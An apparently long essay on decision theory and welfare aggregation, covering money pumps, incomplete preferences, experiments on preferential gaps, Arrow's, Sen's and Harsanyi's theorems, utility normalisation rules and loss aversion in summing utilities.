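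To test whether such inferences are reasonable, Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain similar walks by someone who had previously gone to the café. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the person gave in to temptation or took a longer route to avoid it. The model's inferences therefore seem similar to those people make about one another. But people can't have learned from behaviour alone which choices are mistakes, so they must share normative assumptions as well. Their agreement with the model doesn't show that those assumptions are true.

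Knowing how a person reaches a decision could narrow the possibilities further. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice calls Bob's bet in poker. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. If she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, she wants the money. If she has judged from Bob's confidence that she will probably lose, she wants to please him. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning differs. To use this method on a real player, we would need to know which processes in her brain represent the cards, her opponent's confidence and winning.

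A more practical method is to ask people what they think they are choosing. Sugden discusses a 2016 proposal by the economist Douglas Bernheim, under which a choice is a mistake if the person based it on a description of the options that conflicts with her own information, and would have chosen differently with a correct description. The 2026 experiment by Bernheim and colleagues found misdescriptions of this kind when people mistook riskless options for risky ones. Sugden objects that the definition assumes people choose by describing the options to themselves and then acting on the description. If the patient understands that the treatment has a 10 per cent chance of killing her and still won't accept a higher risk, she hasn't misdescribed anything, so the definition gives the doctor no reason to correct her answer.

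## Whether people should have one utility function, or several

An economist who cannot find a utility function in a person's choices may still think the person should have one, because inconsistent preferences can leave people worse off by their own standards. The best-known argument for this is the money pump.

### The money pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a dean who charges a new professor $20 for each of three changes of contract, the last of which restores the original contract. The same scheme works on the traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff. Starting with a ticket to Amsterdam, she pays an agent $20 to swap it for one to Bangkok, another $20 to swap that for one to Cardiff, and another $20 to swap back to Amsterdam. She preferred each new ticket to the one she gave up, but she ends with her original ticket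 and $60 less, and the agent can start again.

This version fails if she knows what is coming and the agent stops once she refuses an offer. She can foresee that if she accepts Cardiff, she will then trade it for Amsterdam. She likes Bangkok better than Amsterdam, so she keeps Bangkok, and the $20 she paid for it is not a loss.

Gustafsson reorders the offers so that foresight no longer protects her. She again holds Amsterdam, and the agent announces three offers in advance. The agent stops trading as soon as she accepts one.

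1. Keep Amsterdam and pay $20.
2. Swap Amsterdam for Cardiff at no charge.
3. Swap Amsterdam for Bangkok at no charge.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps her Amsterdam ticket for free. But she knows she would accept the last offer, because she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam. Refusing Cardiff therefore means getting Bangkok, so she would accept Cardiff. Refusing the first offer then means getting Cardiff, and she prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff even at a cost of $20, so she pays $20 for the Amsterdam ticket she already had. If small changes in her wealth don't affect her preferences, a longer series of offers can cost her more than $1,000,000.

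The argument assumes that the traveller knows all the offers in advance, since losing to someone better informed would not show a fault in her preferences. It also assumes that she predicts her own later choices correctly, that her preferences stay the same throughout, and that she will pay some sum, however small, for an option she strictly prefers. She must care only about the options still open to her, so offers she has turned down cannot affect her next choice. Finally, "Amsterdam, having paid for it needlessly" must not count as a separate outcome that she likes less than Cardiff. Like Broome, Gustafsson limits such distinctions to those a rational person may care about.

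Few people would trade so willingly. A commenter on *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a LessWrong post, suggests that most people ignore clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick. That may be why nobody gets rich by pumping people whose choices form cycles. Gustafsson's argument depends only on the possibility of such offers, not on how likely the loss is. This makes it harder to refute, but if the traveller never expects to meet such an agent, she has little practical reason to change.

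She might also say that she has no complaint, because each swap in the original scheme gave her something she wanted more than $20. But the swaps left her with Amsterdam at a cost of $60, which by her own preferences is worse than Amsterdam for free. The pump shows that her preferences conflict, but it doesn't show which of them she should give up.

### Which axioms the argument supports

Gustafsson offers a money pump for most of the axioms of expected utility, but some of the arguments depend on others.

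| Requirement | Gustafsson's argument for it | Main further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles | a person with foresight pays for what she could keep | only the options still open matter |
| Completeness | a cautious person with foresight does the same | the same, plus rules for choosing between options she can't rank |
| Transitivity | other violations lead to cycles | completeness |
| Independence | a money pump | completeness and transitivity |
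| Continuity | almost a money pump | completeness |

The money-pump argument is strongest against cycles and weakest for continuity, where even Gustafsson doesn't claim a full money pump. Most of the rest of the argument depends on completeness. Suppose the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but can't compare Cardiff with Amsterdam. Her preferences violate transitivity but don't form a cycle, and Gustafsson objects to them because they are incomplete.

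*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a comparison someone might be unable to make. A woman can stay in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She has no preference between the two. Now suppose the second country adds a grant of $100. She prefers moving with the grant to moving without it, but she may still have no preference between moving with the grant and staying.

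If she had been indifferent at first, the grant should have decided her choice, just as an extra dollar would decide a choice between two identical banknotes. Because it didn't, philosophers say she has a preferential gap rather than indifference between the options.

A gap can lead to a loss. If she has an offer to move with the grant, she might swap it for staying, and later swap staying for moving without the grant. Neither swap goes against a preference, but together they cost her $100. Nothing forces her to make both swaps, so Gustafsson constructs a scheme that does. Suppose she starts with an offer to move with a $200 grant and then hears four more offers, one at a time. Again, accepting one ends the dealing.

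| Offer | Result if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | moves with $100 |
| 2 | moves with nothing |
| 3 | stays |
| 4 | stays and pays $100 |
| Refuses all four | moves with $200 |

At the fourth offer, she has no preference between paying $100 to stay and moving with $200, so she might do either. If she refuses the third offer, she might end up paying $100 to stay, which is worse than staying for free, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to staying for free. If she is cautious, she will accept the third offer. At the second offer, she must therefore choose between moving with nothing and staying, and again might do either. So if she refuses the first offer, she might end up moving with nothing, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to moving with $100. She accepts the first offer and loses $100 that she could have kept.

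The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that she can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues endorse this reply and report that Sami Petersen has since formalised it. Under this rule, if she refuses to move with $100, she won't later move with nothing, and if she refuses to stay for free, she won't later pay to stay. She can therefore safely refuse the first offer, since she will end up either staying for free or moving with $200.

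Gustafsson would object that an option she has turned down is a sunk cost and should not affect what she does now. This is a good objection when someone lets the past override a present preference, but she has no present preference here, so considering the past does not make her act against one. The rule does make her choices depend on her history, so two people with the same preferences and options may act differently. But that is a much smaller fault than throwing away $100, and the money pump argument for completeness seems to fail.

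Gustafsson also answers the complaint that nobody could rank every possible pair of options. A calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, but it can work out any of them. Similarly, complete preferences require only that a person would arrive at a ranking if she compared the options. This argument covers options she has never thought about, but not the case of the woman in the example, who has compared moving with staying and still hasn't ranked them.

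### Consistency as an ideal

Some people defend utility functions as a description of what we would value on reflection, not of how we behave. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people often revise choices that conflict with an axiom so that they fit it. Prospect theory predicts choices better, but hardly anyone argues that people ought to overweight small probabilities. A defender can add that nobody can fully satisfy inconsistent preferences, so replacing them with a consistent approximation loses little.

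Many consistent approximations are possible, such as the three that would remove the traveller's cycle, and we can't choose among them just by keeping whichever preferences are most stable. A father may be fed up with his children more often than he is tired of chocolate, but it would be absurd to conclude that chocolate matters more to him.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a similar objection when they argue that AI designers should not treat expected utility as the standard of rationality. The theory gives no guidance, for example, on whether a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency. Even something that never acts maximises some utility function, so consistency alone rules out very little. They also cite Modibo Camara's result that, for a large class of utility functions, nobody could compute consistent choices in a reasonable time. A person with limited time might therefore do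 better with a rule of thumb that sometimes leads to inconsistent choices.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many decision theorists accept a weaker ideal, which doesn't require a person to have a view about every pair of options. She only has to be able to fill in the missing comparisons without breaking the other rules. The woman deciding whether to move meets this condition, but the traveller with the cycle doesn't. However, the woman could fill in her missing comparison either way, and her present preferences don't favour one over the other.

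### Telling a gap from a tie

Most experiments force people to choose, so people who can't rank two options appear to prefer one or to rank them equally. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let 639 people say that they preferred one of two gambles, ranked them exactly the same, or didn't know how they ranked them. The gambles paid different sums depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. To reward honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti used each person's rankings to predict her choice in a new question and paid her accordingly. They left out any comparison she said she couldn't make.

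Over 50 comparisons, 39 per cent of people said at least once that they didn't know which option they preferred. They said this in only about 3 per cent of comparisons and reported ties in about 5 per cent. When the same people had to choose, they violated transitivity far more often, and missing preferences and ties accounted for about a third of those violations. Some inconsistency in ordinary experiments may therefore arise because people with no preference have to invent one.

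A person might fail to rank two gambles because she is unsure how likely an event is or how much risk she wants. Nielsen and Rigotti found such gaps in the preferences of 43 per cent of those who were unsure of the probability and 36 per cent of those who were sure. Stating the probability didn't reduce the share of people with gaps. This suggests that most of the gaps concern what people want, which a utility function is meant to capture. With more complicated gambles, the share of people reporting a gap rose to 76 per cent.

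Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, studied people's choices instead of their reports. Participants chose between a bet on the colour of a ball from an urn of unknown composition and lotteries with stated chances of winning, or let a random device choose for them. Someone who is indifferent between the bet and a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of winning should take the lottery when its chance rises to 51 per cent. If she still leaves the choice to the device, the small improvement has not made her prefer the lottery. About half the participants made choices that were inconsistent with complete preferences combined with a standard assumption about mixing in known chances.

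But people may also randomise because they like to hedge. A second experiment therefore measured how much people would pay for the random device. Someone who values hedging should be willing to pay for it, but someone who can't decide need not be. The earlier abstract of *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* rejects probability weighting, mistakes and intransitive indifference as explanations of the behaviour.

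*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) objects that Nielsen and Rigotti's payment method doesn't guarantee honest answers and gives people no way to express a preference for randomising. In its experiment, 218 people bet on which of two shapes was larger. They could randomise between the two bets and, for each bet, could report a range of winning chances that they found hard to compare with it. The researchers worked out which combinations of answers a very broad class of complete preferences could produce. People randomised in 63 per cent of rounds. Indifference could explain 32 per cent of those cases and hedging another 38 per cent, while the remaining 30 per cent fitted no complete preferences in the class.

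People were about equally good at picking the larger of two squares and the larger of two rectangles, with success rates of 58 and 55 per cent. But they valued both bets at exactly 50 per cent in half of the rounds with squares, and in only 18 per cent of those with rectangles. With the rectangles, which differ in both height and width, they more often gave a range. A tie and a gap can therefore lead to similar success rates, even though people answer differently when they can express which one they have. However, everyone in this experiment wanted the same prize, so the gaps were in their beliefs, not their tastes.

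### A set of utility functions

If a person's preferences are incomplete but otherwise satisfy the axioms, a set of utility functions can represent them. Nielsen and Rigotti trace the approach to Robert Aumann's work of 1962. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the general theorem in 2004. For a set U, the rule is:

L is at least as good as M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every utility function u in U.

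If some functions in the set rank L higher and others rank M higher, the person has no preference between L and M. Suppose the traveller's preferences no longer form a cycle. She likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, but is unsure where Bangkok belongs between them. We can represent her preferences with two utility functions. As before, a 0.5-ticket gives a 50 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 50 per cent chance of Amsterdam.

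| Option | First function | Second function | Compared with Bangkok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 0.40 | – |
| 0.3-ticket | 0.30 | 0.30 | worse |
| 0.5-ticket | 0.50 | 0.50 | gap |
| 0.51-ticket | 0.51 | 0.51 | gap |
| 0.8-ticket | 0.80 | 0.80 | better |

She prefers the 0.51-ticket to the 0.5-ticket, but has no preference between Bangkok and either ticket. No single utility function can produce this pattern, because Bangkok's utility would have to equal both 0.5 and 0.51.

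The set is not unique either. We can multiply either function by a positive number or add a constant to it without changing the other. We can also add a function that gives Bangkok 0.6, because it is a weighted average of the original two and so agrees with them whenever they agree about a pair of lotteries. But we can't add one that gives Bangkok 0.85, because the functions would then no longer all rank the 0.8-ticket above Bangkok, as she does.

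Two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same larger set. This larger set contains every sum of the original set's members with non-negative weights, plus any constant, and the limits of such sums. If we fix Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, the traveller's preferences determine that Bangkok's utility ranges from 0.40 to 0.75, but they don't determine a point within that range. If her preferences were complete, the range would be a single point, and her utility function would be unique up to positive affine transformation.

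A set of utility functions often doesn't settle what she should do. If she is offered Bangkok, the 0.3-ticket and the 0.5-ticket, she can rule out the 0.3-ticket, but the rule doesn't decide between the other two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to narrow the choice. A cautious one is to pick the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Bangkok's lowest is 0.40 and the 0.5-ticket's is 0.50, so she would take the 0.5-ticket.

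But this result depends on how the two functions are scaled. If we multiply the first function by 0.4, which changes none of her preferences, it gives Bangkok 0.30 and the ticket 0.20. These are now the lowest figures for each option, so the same cautious rule selects Bangkok. To use the rule, she must decide how to scale the two functions relative to each other, and her preferences don't determine that.

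Sets of utility functions also can't represent intransitive preferences, because unanimous agreement among the functions is always transitive. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports an experiment on choice under uncertainty in which incompleteness and intransitivity appeared together. Theorists have shown that preferences can in principle have both features, but nobody has yet tested a model of such preferences that keeps the independence axiom.

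### Choices that agree across frames

Gaps in preferences can also come from how an experimenter presents the options. When people's preferences change with how the options are described or how the question is asked, *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) treats this as a sign that they have no clear preference. A researcher can avoid the problem by studying only one method, such as choice, but the resulting ranking describes only what people do under that method.

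In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available, however the choice is presented. Suppose a student, like those in the 1990 experiment, values a coffee mug at just over $7 as a seller and just over $3 as a chooser. The rule puts the mug above $3 and below $8. It doesn't rank the mug against $5, because she would keep the mug as a seller and take the money as a chooser. An economist can use the rule without deciding which valuation is the mistake.

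If a person's choices within each frame fit a utility function, the rule amounts to requiring all those functions to agree. The rule also works when the choices don't fit one. Suppose the traveller with the cycle picks Cardiff when all three cities are on offer. Amsterdam then no longer counts as better than Cardiff, because she has chosen Cardiff with Amsterdam available. Cardiff doesn't count as better than Amsterdam either, because she picks Amsterdam when those are the only two. Cardiff still ranks above Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam, so the cycle is gone, but the ranking is not transitive because Cardiff and Amsterdam are unranked.

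The rule can never produce a cycle among options that a person could face together. If every option on a menu had a better one on the same menu, she could never choose from it, yet people do choose.

Under this rule, each additional frame can only remove rankings. If an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for a keyboard, the rule can't rank the keyboard against any sum between the lowest and highest amounts she would pay. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to discard frames in which people misunderstand their options. This restores some rankings, but it requires the same kind of judgement about mistakes that the rule was meant to avoid. The rule also treats a mistake as a preference if the person makes it in every frame.

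### A person as several agents

We can also think of the woman deciding whether to move as two agents, one who cares about freedom and one who cares about security. Each has an ordinary utility function. If we count an option as better only when both prefer it, we have a set of utility functions again, with the same gaps in her preferences.

Letting the agents take turns would fit people whose choices vary with their surroundings, but it can make those people vulnerable to a money pump again. If the agent who cares about security pays $20 to book the move and the other later pays $20 to cancel it, the woman has lost $40 and is still at home, even though each agent was consistent.

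Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a model in which a person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs those values against one another as far as she can, and then decides. In a familiar setting, she may be willing to settle every trade-off, and a single utility function will describe her preferences there. In other settings, she may settle only some trade-offs, leaving some options unranked against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that a machine built to maximise one function would steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before those people had formed any preference between them.

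Adding up the agents' utilities with fixed weights would remove every gap, but choosing the weights raises the same problem as adding the utilities of different people. Adding them up this way would also misdescribe the woman's hesitation, because if the weights made moving and staying exactly equal, a grant of $100 would be enough to make her move.

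## Adding utilities across people

Fixed weights would settle the conflict between the woman's desire for freedom and her desire for security, but her preferences don't supply those weights. The same problem arises between two people, even if each has consistent preferences. We can isolate this problem by assuming that everyone's preferences satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so each person has a utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformation.

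### Units and constants

Ann and Ben have to choose between two options, X and Y, and agree to take the one with the higher total utility.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 6 |
| Total after doubling Ben's numbers | 10 | 12 |
| Total after adding 100 to Ben's numbers | 110 | 106 |

Suppose one person assigns utility 10 to option X and 0 to option Y, while Ben assigns 0 to X and 6 to Y. Adding their utilities puts X ahead by 10 to 6. Doubling Ben's utilities changes none of his preferences, even between lotteries, but it puts Y ahead by 12 to 10. Adding 100 to each of Ben's original utilities also leaves his preferences unchanged, and X stays ahead by 4.

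In general, suppose we multiply each person's utilities by a positive number aᵢ and add a constant bᵢ. The total for X then exceeds the total for Y by

a₁(u₁(X) − u₁(Y)) + … + aₙ(uₙ(X) − uₙ(Y)).

The constants don't affect which total is higher, because each of them appears in both totals. For Ann and Ben, Y has the higher total whenever Ben's multiplier is more than five thirds of Ann's. Constants matter only if the options contain different people. If Ann were deciding whether to have a child, adding 100 to the child's numbers would raise only the total for the option in which the child exists.

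To add utilities, we therefore need an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. Preferences alone don't provide one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two travellers who share the preferences in the holiday example. Both have utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1, but one may find Amsterdam unbearable and Cardiff wonderful, while the other finds all three cities rather dull. If only one of them can go to Cardiff, their utility functions don't show who would gain more.

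### Arrow's theorem

We could avoid units by using only people's rankings. Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets all of the following conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out.

- The method turns every possible combination of complete and transitive rankings into a complete and transitive social ranking.
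- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the social ranking agrees.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the social ranking always matches.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is different from the independence axiom for lotteries.

Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. Suppose Ann ranks three options XYZ from best to worst, Ben ranks them YZX, and Carla ranks them ZXY. Two of the three people prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

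A standard proof of the theorem relies on the same pattern of rankings. A group is decisive if the social ranking agrees with its members whenever they all strictly prefer one option to another, whatever everyone else prefers. The second condition makes the whole population decisive. Take any decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts, Red and Blue. Let Red rank the options X, Y, Z, let Blue rank them Y, Z, X, and let everybody outside the group rank them Z, X, Y.

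Red and Blue both prefer Y to Z, so Y is socially above Z. If X is also socially above Z, then Red has prevailed on that pair, although everyone else prefers Z to X. If X is not above Z, then Z is at least as high as X, so Y must be above X by transitivity. Blue has then prevailed on that pair, although everyone else prefers X to Y. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed against everyone else.

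By independence, that group prevails on the same pair wherever people rank the third option. It also prevails on every other pair. Suppose Red prevails on X over Z. Let Red rank the options X, Z, Y, and let everyone else put Z above both X and Y. Then X is socially above Z because Red prevails, and Z is above Y because everyone agrees, so X is above Y. The others could have ranked X and Y in either order, so Red always prevails on X over Y too. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, which makes Red decisive. We can then split Red and repeat the argument until the decisive group has only one member, who is a dictator.

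Many people would give up independence to escape this result. With four candidates, the Borda count, for example, gives four points to each voter's first choice, three to the second, two to the third and one to the last. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to last place, A wins 10 to 9, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

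Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to let people grade the options, for example as "good" or "poor", and rank the options by their median grades. This method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. But it requires people to mean the same thing by "good", which is already a kind of interpersonal comparison. If people's standards can differ freely, an impossibility theorem similar to Arrow's applies.

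### Why cardinal utility does not help

Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds when the method can use everyone's cardinal utilities but cannot compare them between people.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give the key step in showing that Arrow's theorem applies when utilities are not comparable between people. Without comparability, the social ranking must stay the same when we apply a different positive affine transformation to each person's utilities. By independence, the social ranking of X and Y may depend only on people's utilities for X and Y. But a positive affine transformation can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. Ben's 0 and 6 become 3 and 5 if we divide by three and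 add 3, or 0 and 6,000 if we multiply by a thousand. The ranking method must treat all these pairs alike, so it can use only the fact that Ben prefers Y to X, which is the information Arrow allowed.

Cardinal utility contains more information than a ranking, but the extra information involves at least three options. For example, Ben's preference for Y over X might be twice as strong as his preference for X over Z. Independence prevents us from using that fact when we rank X against Y. To escape Sen's result while respecting unanimity and avoiding a dictator, we must therefore either compare utilities between people directly or let other options affect the ranking.

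If we can compare how well off different people are, but not the size of their gains, we can rank options by the position of the worst-off person. If we can compare both, and there are at least three people, adding utilities is the only method that treats everyone alike, ranks an option higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, avoids sudden jumps, and ignores people whom the choice doesn't affect. These theorems assume that we can already make comparisons between people, and don't provide a way to make them.

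### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 seems to justify adding utilities without assuming any comparisons. It requires the social preferences, as well as each person's, to satisfy the axioms of expected utility. It also requires them to respect unanimity about lotteries. If everyone finds L at least as good as M, then L must be socially at least as good, and strictly better if anyone strictly prefers it. Social utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from a constant:

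U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c, where every weight is positive.

To see why, suppose a compromise V gives Ann 5 and Ben 3 for certain. A coin toss between X and Y gives them the same expected utilities, so both are indifferent between V and the toss. Social preferences must then rank V and the toss equally. Since social preferences also follow expected utility, the social utility of V must be halfway between those of X and Y. The same holds for every other mixture, so social utility must rise in a straight line with each person's utility.

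Each person finds the coin toss as good as V beforehand, but the toss always leaves one of them with nothing, while V guarantees both of them something. The unanimity condition for lotteries does not allow society to prefer V for that reason. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the condition.

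Even if we accept all of Harsanyi's conditions, they do not determine the weights. With equal weights, X beats Y by 10 to 6. If Ben's weight is twice Ann's, Y beats X by 12 to 10. Both social rankings satisfy every condition in the theorem. Once we have chosen a social ranking and a scale for each person, the weights are unique, provided that each person has a preference between some two lotteries that leave everyone else indifferent. But if we double Ben's numbers and keep the same social ranking, his weight halves. Changing a person's weight has the same effect on the social ranking as changing the unit of their utility, and Ann's and Ben's preferences do not determine the weights or the units.

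*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* derives the weights from a social planner's choices. Suppose a planner would accept at most a two-percentage-point fall in Ben's chance of getting his favourite option in exchange for a one-point rise in Ann's chance of getting hers. (Each person's chance of getting their least favourite option changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.) If we score everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1, Ann's weight is twice Ben's. These weights reflect how this planner compares Ann and Ben, and another planner could compare them differently.

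Harsanyi also asked which option an impartial observer would choose if they had an equal chance of becoming Ann or Ben. The observer's expected utility would be 5 from X and 3 from Y, but if we doubled Ben's numbers, it would be 5 from X and 6 from Y. So the observer must already have decided how being Ann with X compares with being Ben with Y.

The aggregation theorem also allows the weights to change when people's preferences change, because it applies to only one set of preferences at a time. Mongin (1994) proved a version that covers many sets at once. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) reports Mongin's argument that social preferences satisfying the independence axiom already imply comparisons of people's gains and losses. This argument is plausible, but it explains what a set of weights means without determining which weights to use.

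### Is it a sum of welfare?

Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that even if we agree on the weights, Harsanyi's total need not be a total of welfare, which is what utilitarians want to maximise. In Broome's example of the hours of philosophy, a cautious person's utility was the square root of her good. If Ann and Ben are both like her, and count equally, the total of their utilities and the total of their good can rank outcomes differently.

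| Distribution | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Equal | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

A utilitarian would choose the unequal distribution, but Harsanyi's formula ranks the equal one higher. The formula adds one set of numbers that represents people's preferences between lotteries. Arrow pointed out that other sets represent those preferences equally well under a different rule.

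Harsanyi replied that Sen actually agreed with him but made it look like a disagreement. He thought that if we always choose the policy with the highest weighted sum of these utilities, we gain nothing by refusing to call them welfare. But the table shows a real disagreement for anyone who believes that welfare has its own scale. Sen believed this and was willing to rely on introspection for it.

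Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. She argues that before the 1940s, words like "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity. People could say which of two lives was better for someone, but there were several ways to turn that ranking into a scale, and ordinary usage didn't settle which was meant. On her view, Harsanyi was proposing a way to make a vague word precise, not confusing two quantities.

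This answers the charge of confusion, but it gives no reason to prefer Harsanyi's scale to its rivals. The cautious traveller's riskless scale and lottery scale gave Bangkok different values, and each is a reasonable candidate for measuring her well-being. If both count as measures of well-being, which policy maximises total well-being can depend on which scale we use.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) try to repair the argument formally by adding assumptions to the theorem that give its conclusion a utilitarian interpretation. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers a proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse. He grants that it identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still doesn't think it provides the normative support Harsanyi needs. I think settling the dispute requires a judgement about what should count,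 because people's preferences are the same whichever scale we choose.

### Equal ranges and equal variances

The most popular way to fix the units is relative utilitarianism, which assigns 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best before adding. Ann's 10 and 0 become 1 and 0, and Ben's 0 and 6 become 0 and 1, so X and Y tie. Doubling Ben's original numbers no longer changes the result.

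Now add a third option, W, which Ann puts halfway between X and Y but which would be terrible for Ben.

| | X | Y | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben, before rescaling | 0 | 1 | −9 |
| Ben, after rescaling | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Total after rescaling | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

X now beats Y by 1.9 to 1.0, and W comes last. Nobody has changed their mind about X and Y, but Ben's preference for Y counts for a tenth as much as before because the options now include W, which he considers worse than both.

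Dhillon and Mertens (1999) accept this consequence in *Relative Utilitarianism*. They argue that if comparisons between people must rest on their preferences, the evidence that someone strongly prefers X to Y must come from how that person compares both with other options. They therefore reject independence of irrelevant alternatives, and show that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. Their argument explains why some other option has to matter, but it is still odd that W should matter in this way, because Ben's horror of W is no evidence that he cares less about getting Y.

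Other rules have the same problem. To show that equal ranges were not the only symmetrical choice, Sen suggested giving each person's worst option 0 and making their utilities add up to 1. We could also give everyone's utilities the same variance, the average squared distance from their mean. The table shows the weight of Ann's preference for X over Y divided by the weight of Ben's opposite preference. Ann again puts option Z halfway between X and Y, but Ben finds it exactly as good as Y.

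| Rule | Only X and Y | With W | With Z instead of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Worst option 0, total 1 | 1 | 12.7 | 1.33 |
| Equal variances | 1 | 11.0 | 1.15 |

Equal variances do no better with W, and the variance also changes when we add Z, which leaves both ranges alone.

If we recompute the scales for every menu, the results can even form a cycle. On a menu of two options, everyone with a preference gives one option 1 and the other 0, so adding equal-range utilities is the same as majority voting. Ann, Ben and Carla would therefore produce the same cycle as before. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* shows that all rules of this kind can produce cycles, and recommends fixing each scale once, over all the options that might come up. This removes the cycles, but somebody has to decide which options might come up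 and, if the scales equalize variances, how likely each one is. For example, X beats Y if W is on the list, even when W is unavailable, but X and Y tie if W is left off.

The same work argues for scaling people's utilities to equal variances because equal ranges give some people too much influence. Suppose there are 100 options. Ann gives half of them 1 and the other half 0. Ben gives one option 1, one option 0, half of the rest 0.45, and the other half 0.55. Their ranges are equal, but when they disagree, Ann usually has ten times as much at stake as Ben. Rescaling their utilities to equal variances reduces this to less than twice as much.

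Sen's alternative does badly by this standard of equal influence. Suppose Ann finds nine of ten options equally good and the tenth terrible, while Ben finds nine equally bad and the tenth wonderful. Their utilities are mirror images, yet Ben's one strong preference counts nine times as much as Ann's. Equalizing either the ranges or the variances of their utilities would give their preferences the same weight.

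But equal influence is an ideal of fairness, and it may have little to do with who gains more. Karni and Weymark add an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's conditions. Suppose a change raises Ann from 0.5 to 0.8 on her 0–1 scale, lowers Ben from 0.6 to 0.3 on his, and leaves everyone else indifferent. The axiom makes the change socially neutral, so 0.3 times Ann's weight must equal 0.3 times Ben's, and their weights are equal. The proof depends on Karni and Weymark's prior decision to measure gains on these scales, which they explicitly defend as an ethical judgement that we should treat people as equally capable of well-being, even if they are not.

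That judgement suits voting, where nobody should get more influence by having stronger feelings, but it is much less attractive in a hospital. If one patient's options range from agony to health, and another's from a mild headache to health, giving both patients' utilities the same range makes relieving the headache count as much as ending the agony.

Francis Edgeworth instead proposed a natural unit, the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice. If Ann can distinguish forty steps between her worst and best dinners, and Ben only five, her best dinner counts for eight times as much as his. We could in principle count these steps without relying on anyone's ethical views, but we would still have to assume that each step is worth the same to everyone. Ann may simply have a more discerning palate.

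## How biases change the aggregation of values

Even if Ann and Ben have settled how to compare their gains, so that 100 means the same for both, adding their utilities still requires a single number for what each outcome is worth to each of them. People who are loss-averse, weight probabilities unevenly or respond to wording don't provide a single number. The totals can also be inconsistent even when each person's own ranking is consistent.

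### Loss aversion in a sum

Suppose Ann and Ben each value a gain of 100 at 100 and a loss of 100 at −200. If Ann has 100 that could go to Ben, moving it scores 100 − 200 = −100, so a planner who adds up these values leaves it with Ann. If Ben had started with the money, moving it to Ann would also score −100, and the planner would leave it with Ben. The planner's ranking of the two distributions therefore depends on who starts with the money.

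Ann and Ben each rank sure sums the same way from either starting point. The starting point changes only the size of their stakes, but that is enough to reverse the total.

Suppose Ann values a garden at 100 and Ben values it at 150 when they stand to gain it, and each values it twice as much when they stand to lose it.

| Present owner | Proposal | Gain | Loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | give it to Ann | 100 | 0 | 100 |
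| nobody | give it to Ben | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Ann | move it to Ben | 150 | −200 | −50 |
| Ben | move it to Ann | 100 | −300 | −200 |

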